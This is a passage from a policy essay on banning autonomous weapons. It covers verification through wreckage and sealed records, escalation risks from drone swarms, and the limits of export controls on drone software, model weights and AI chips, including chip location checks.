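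Kallenborn would look for evidence in the flight logs, images and components of drones recovered from the battlefield. A drone with no means of receiving remote commands almost certainly operated autonomously. Kallenborn also regards the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities, but this seems too confident. Mittelsteadt notes that an ordinary processor may be enough to run AI on a small drone, and investigators will most often find small drones. Finding an AI chip also proves little, since the chip may only help the drone reach a target that a person picked. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators know their designs less well than those of commercial models.

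As Kallenborn recounts, a UN report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Türkiye's defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology. A wreck might have shown only what the drone could do, while the dispute was about what happened in one attack. A sealed record from a control station would have been much better evidence of that.

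Wreckage would be more useful for checking compliance if the treaty also required glass boxes. A recovered drone without one would violate the treaty regardless of what its software could do, so unregistered weapons would be riskier to use, at least where enough of the drone survives to tell.

### How much verification a ban needs

Many arms control agreements have worked without inspectors. Scharre and Lamberth reviewed attempts from antiquity onwards and concluded that success depends on whether states want restraint and whether it is feasible. In deciding whether they want it, states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. Feasibility depends on a clear rule that armies can follow, some way of seeing whether others follow it, and the number of countries that have to cooperate. States can often observe one another without a formal system. The 1899 ban on expanding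 bullets, the 1925 Geneva Protocol on poison gas and the CCW all lack formal verification. Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies in wartime hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind.

The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has held up well so far without inspections. According to Vaynman and Volpe, states have relied on their own intelligence to monitor limits on laser weapons. But this was a fairly easy case, because armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily. Those give them much of the same advantage, so they gain little by cheating. Autonomous attack is more tempting because it still works when radio links fail, and it leaves no distinctive injury.

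Even so, a humanitarian rule could tolerate imperfect verification. Suppose states banned autonomous attacks on people because they objected to machines deciding whom to kill. An army that broke the rule a few times would gravely wrong its victims, but it would hardly overturn the military balance, so other states would not need to break the rule to protect themselves. If the army broke the rule regularly, an audit would probably reveal it, and the evidence would still be useful for prosecutions or sanctions months later. For a rule of this kind, the second premise is too strong if it means that a ban needs inspections before anyone signs.

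Altmann and Sauer want a ban for a different reason, to prevent arms races and accidental escalation. They imagine two swarms close to each other in a crisis, each with software that must react to signs of attack within a split second. If one swarm's software misclassified a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, it could start a war before anyone had time to check. They also fear that swarms would give an advantage to whoever struck first and could threaten nuclear forces.

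Hidden cheating does far more damage here. A state that secretly kept an autonomous mode might win the opening battle, and its rivals, fearing this, would have reason to keep one too. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described this pressure in remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote. He said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things faster than human reaction, such as cyber warfare, but might have to reconsider if it faced "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines".

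Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that verification should reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. An audit several months after a surprise swarm attack can't meet that standard. Altmann and Sauer nevertheless recommend glass boxes, and they cite the blinding-laser protocol as an example of banning a practice without banning the technology. The protocol is a good model for wording such a ban, but weak evidence that rival powers would trust each other to give up autonomous swarms. Gubrud and Altmann were more careful in 2013, when they thought their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at nonstrategic military targets but said that strategic weapons might need stronger ones.

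Those stronger measures would probably have to limit something that other states can see as it happens. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules for how autonomous ships behave near other vessels, and a navy could observe that behavior without access to anyone's code. Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading military powers to limit encounters between swarms and to put nuclear weapons off limits as targets, but they thought it unlikely that any state with autonomous weapons would accept the loss of military capability.

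## Controlling exports of software, know-how and chips

An export licensing officer can demand source code, emails and sales records from the company that wrote the drone's software update, because the company is in the officer's own country. This is a large advantage over a treaty inspector, since an army would never show such material to foreigners. The fourth premise is the stronger claim that export controls avoid the problems of definition and verification altogether.

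### How a licence works

Governments coordinate export controls mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on one list of military goods and another of dual-use goods. It isn't a treaty, so each member has to write the lists into its own law. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) combines the dual-use list with those of similar groups for nuclear, chemical and missile technology. It forms Annex I of Regulation 2021/821 and binds every EU member directly, but national authorities issue the licences and military goods remain under national law. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons on the US Munitions List, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use items on a separate list (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025).

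The procedure is similar in most countries.

1. The exporter compares its product with the lists. Many entries give measurable thresholds, such as how long a drone can fly. The exporter does this classification itself.
2. If the product is listed, the exporter applies for a licence and names the recipient and the intended use.
3. The authority checks both, then grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions.
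4. The exporter keeps records, which the authority can audit. Sometimes officials also visit the recipient.
5. Violators face fines, a ban on exporting or prison.

Even an unlisted product may need a licence under a "catch-all" clause, which depends on who will use it and for what.

Any government can adopt these controls alone, but the shared lists need consensus, and Russia belongs to Wassenaar as well as to the CCW. In a memorandum on its latest update, the European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for difficulties in reaching agreement. The EU's members had therefore accepted extra commitments in May 2025, and the Commission added the items these covered to the EU list. States can thus get around a veto much more easily on export controls than in the CCW. But their lists then diverge, and a buyer can look for the country with the shortest one.

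### Licensing every armed drone

The US Munitions List, as reproduced in the online federal code (eCFR), covers armed aircraft "whether manned, unmanned, remotely piloted, or optionally piloted". It also covers directly related technical data, including software. An armed drone therefore needs an export licence both before and after a software update, and nobody has to decide whether it is autonomous.

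This supports the fourth premise. A ban on all armed drones would be unrealistic, but a licensing rule can cover them all with few drawbacks, because the licensing officer can still approve individual exports.

The list contains binding definitions of autonomy. One entry covers flight control systems that let drones, without human input, avoid collisions, fly in formation and adapt to threats or, if armed, "coordinate targeting". Another covers systems that change an aircraft's path without pilot input to reduce the risk from hostile threats. These entries suggest that the law can define autonomy in software, but they are narrow. A single drone that hunts for a tank by itself fits neither definition and needs a licence only because it is armed.

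The problem of definition returns when a licensing officer has to decide which applications to refuse. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI points out that treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons tell officers when to deny a licence, but no convention or clear norm does so for AI in conventional weapons. An officer who has already approved remotely operated drones for a friendly army has no agreed reason to refuse a software update that makes them autonomous. Export controls can cover autonomous weapons without defining them, but refusing an export because the weapon is autonomous requires something like the definition that states have been debating in Geneva.

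### Where the definition problem returns

An export control list may include a drone but probably omits much of the software that makes it autonomous. According to Brockmann, software needs a licence if a list describes it, or if somebody "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. States differ in how strictly they apply this test. Controls on technical information cover only what a developer needs to reach the performance specified in the list. Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt.

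Suppose the update has four parts. The first is a general object-detection network, which is largely exempt because anyone can download it. The second is a collection of thermal images with the tanks labelled. Brockmann suggests treating such labelling as a sign of the developer's intent, and notes that arms companies often prepare their own data, which makes the purpose easier to establish. The third is the network after training on those images, which is a stronger candidate for control. The fourth passes the network's result to the weapon release and is plainly weapon software.

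An army could avoid most of these controls by writing the fourth part itself. It might buy a civilian program made for filming car races, which keeps a camera pointed at a moving vehicle, and connect it to a warhead. Nobody specially designed the program for a weapon, so it would probably need no licence.

The experts in Geneva chose a test based on capability rather than design. Export controls sensibly rely on design, because a capability test would cover nearly all software that recognises objects. Brockmann thinks controlling every widely applicable model and data set would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

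Catch-all clauses are supposed to fill this gap. Under the common international standard, they cover unlisted software meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. Most countries are under no such embargo. The clauses also depend on how the buyer intends to use the software, and the buyer may lie about that, for example by saying that the tracker is for filming races.

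The United States has recently moved further towards judging exports by their intended users and uses. In August 2026 BIS raised the endurance at which national security controls apply to certain civilian drones from 30 minutes to three hours, and removed those controls from the software and know-how for drones below the new limit. It also dropped tolerance of wind gusts as a criterion. According to *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, BIS had concluded that many of its traditional criteria no longer drew meaningful distinctions because commercial drones were available worldwide. BIS kept its controls on military users and uses.

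Small attack drones often fly for less than half an hour. An armed one still needs a licence. For a civilian model that a buyer could arm, the US rules now depend mainly on who the buyer is and what the exporter knows about the buyer's plans.

### Four ways to send the update

Now suppose that the company's update clearly needs a licence, and the company sends it to a foreign army without one.

| Route | Does it need a licence? | How might the authority find out? |
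|---|---|---|
| The army downloads the update from a server | Yes, but states disagree about which step is the export | From server logs, if it audits the company |
| The company emails it | Yes | From stored emails, or an employee who reports it |
| The army's engineers log in to a server in the company's country | Yes if they can copy or read the code; unclear if they only run it | From login records, which may show little more than an account name |
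| The company teaches a visiting engineer how to write it | Yes under US rules; generally not under British rules if the knowledge stays in Britain | From visa or university records, or a colleague |

The uncertainty about downloads and remote access is partly legal. Brockmann and Lauriane Héau found that states differ in how they apply export controls to cloud computing, according to WorldECR (2025). Germany's authority requires a licence when an exporter uploads controlled software. Programs that customers use over the internet but never download are a harder case. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE complained in *Export Controls Tech Transfers* (2021) that the EU's definition of an export was ambiguous for software and know-how.

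US and UK rules differ more clearly on teaching. US rules treat training foreigners to use or develop a listed weapon as a service that needs a licence, even inside the United States. UK controls depend on whether the knowledge goes to a person or destination overseas and generally disregard nationality, according to the UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology*.

Violations are harder to find than to define. Software and know-how sent by email do not pass through customs, so Brockmann expects enforcement to rely on specialised audits with digital forensics. Another SIPRI analysis, on spyware, warns that licensing authorities may lack this skill. Authorities also need to know whom to audit. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *The Militarization of Technology*, describe how the military use of civilian technology draws in a wider range of companies and research institutes, and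 some of these may not realise that they are exporters.

The records are weaker evidence than the sealed attack records that Gubrud and Altmann proposed. The exporter keeps its own logs and could delete them, and no outside body holds a hash that would reveal the deletion. But the police can seize a company's computers and question its staff, which treaty inspectors could never do to an army.

In 2008 a US jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, over research on plasma devices for controlling military drones. Roth had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with restricted data, and had taken some of it to China. He was sentenced to four years in prison. What he did is almost the same as teaching a foreign engineer, so the law can reach that kind of transfer. But the Air Force was paying for the research, and the university's export control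 officer had warned Roth, which gave prosecutors good leads. A freelance programmer who explained target recognition over a video call would leave much less evidence. Nobody knows how many transfers go unnoticed, so we can infer little from a conviction about how well the controls work overall.

### The control on model weights

The most ambitious attempt to control AI software was the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which added a control on the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. According to JD Supra, the framework required a licence worldwide for models trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

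The control on model weights never took practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, after protests from industry and US partners, and BIS formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The withdrawal shows that such a control is politically fragile. Whether BIS could have caught someone copying the weights is unknown, because it never tried.

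The episode also says very little about weapon software. ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising images, dates from 2015. Training it involves about 1.28 million pictures, shown 90 times each, at roughly 2.5 × 10^10 operations per picture:

1.28 × 10^6 × 90 × 2.5 × 10^10 ≈ 3 × 10^18 operations

That is less than one 30-millionth of the threshold. A network that recognises tanks could be a similar size. A threshold low enough to cover it would also have covered much of civilian AI, and would not have applied to the many networks whose weights are already public. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why US agencies have imposed few of them.

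### Chips and location checks

Export controls look much more promising for chips, which are physical and which only a few firms can make in their most advanced form. Scharre argued in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that controls on hardware could slow the spread of the most capable models, because training them takes so many advanced chips. Better algorithms reduce the number needed over time, so the controls would delay the spread rather than prevent it. Although a ban that lasts only two years has failed, delay is a reasonable aim for export controls, because a government gains something by keeping a rival two years behind even if the rival eventually catches up.

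Even physical goods get past export controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, also writing for CNAS, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The width of that range suggests that smuggled chips are hard to count. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) describes BIS as chronically understaffed and says that it mostly punishes violations after they happen. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report export violations, according to NewKerala (2026).

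The proposed Chip Security Act would make exporters check where their chips are. It had not become law by mid-November 2026, when Congress was considering including it in the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism could be an inspection, a statement from the company or a signal from the chip. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so a company could move anything incriminating before the auditors came.

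A timed signal is harder to cheat. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. A reply from Beijing, some 4,300 kilometres away, would take at least 43 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is but never closer, so a smuggler would have to extract the key to make the chip seem closer.

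The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that representatives of Nvidia, an association member, had privately told him they could implement the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing. Dorsey (2026) adds in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated checks based on signal delay with Nvidia's H100 chips. The objection that tracking is infeasible therefore seems weak. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raises a better objection, that location checks could create new security weaknesses in the chips.

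A chip's location doesn't show what it is computing or for whom. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without moving any of them. Under a rule BIS issued in November 2026 for such cases, exporters need a licence if they know that their advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million on a scale that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Even chip controls therefore now depend partly on intangible access and on what the exporter knows.

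### Do small drones need restricted chips?

Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, falls far below the main threshold that BIS set for a single chip in 2023. It performs about 33 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 270, while the threshold is 4,800. Mittelsteadt noted that an ordinary processor may also be enough for AI on a small drone.

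Export controls on powerful chips would also do little to prevent training. One H100 could train a network like ResNet-50 in about a day, so a developer would need only one smuggled or rented chip, or a few good gaming cards and more time. Governments could extend controls to small chips, but then they would have to license parts for farm robots, security cameras and phones, and the dual-use problem would be as bad as it is for software.

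Chip controls could matter more for other military systems. An army might need many advanced chips to train a large swarm in simulation, or to run a general model that plans attacks across a front. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls are unlikely to achieve their aims even for advanced AI, because the technology has outgrown them. Either way, the evidence on chips concerns big models in data centres, so it can't show that export controls would stop anyone from getting the updated drone.

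### Export controls as part of a ban

A treaty could forbid its parties to transfer autonomous weapons as well as to use them. The blinding-laser protocol does this for blinding lasers, and the December 2025 draft in Geneva also covered transfers before the chair dropped that paragraph. A party could hardly keep such a promise without export controls, because companies make and sell most weapons and the state needs a way to stop private sales. It would have to list the weapon, require a licence to export it and then refuse to grant one.

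The treaty would help the licensing officer in return. Brockmann suggests that states declare which uses of AI should trigger controls, and gives integration in fully autonomous weapons as an example. A treaty could supply that declaration, so an officer who received an application to export the update would know how to handle it. It could also give the parties a common reason for refusal, so a buyer whom one party turned down could not simply go to another. The treaty would not make the emailed update easier to detect, however, and states outside it could still sell.
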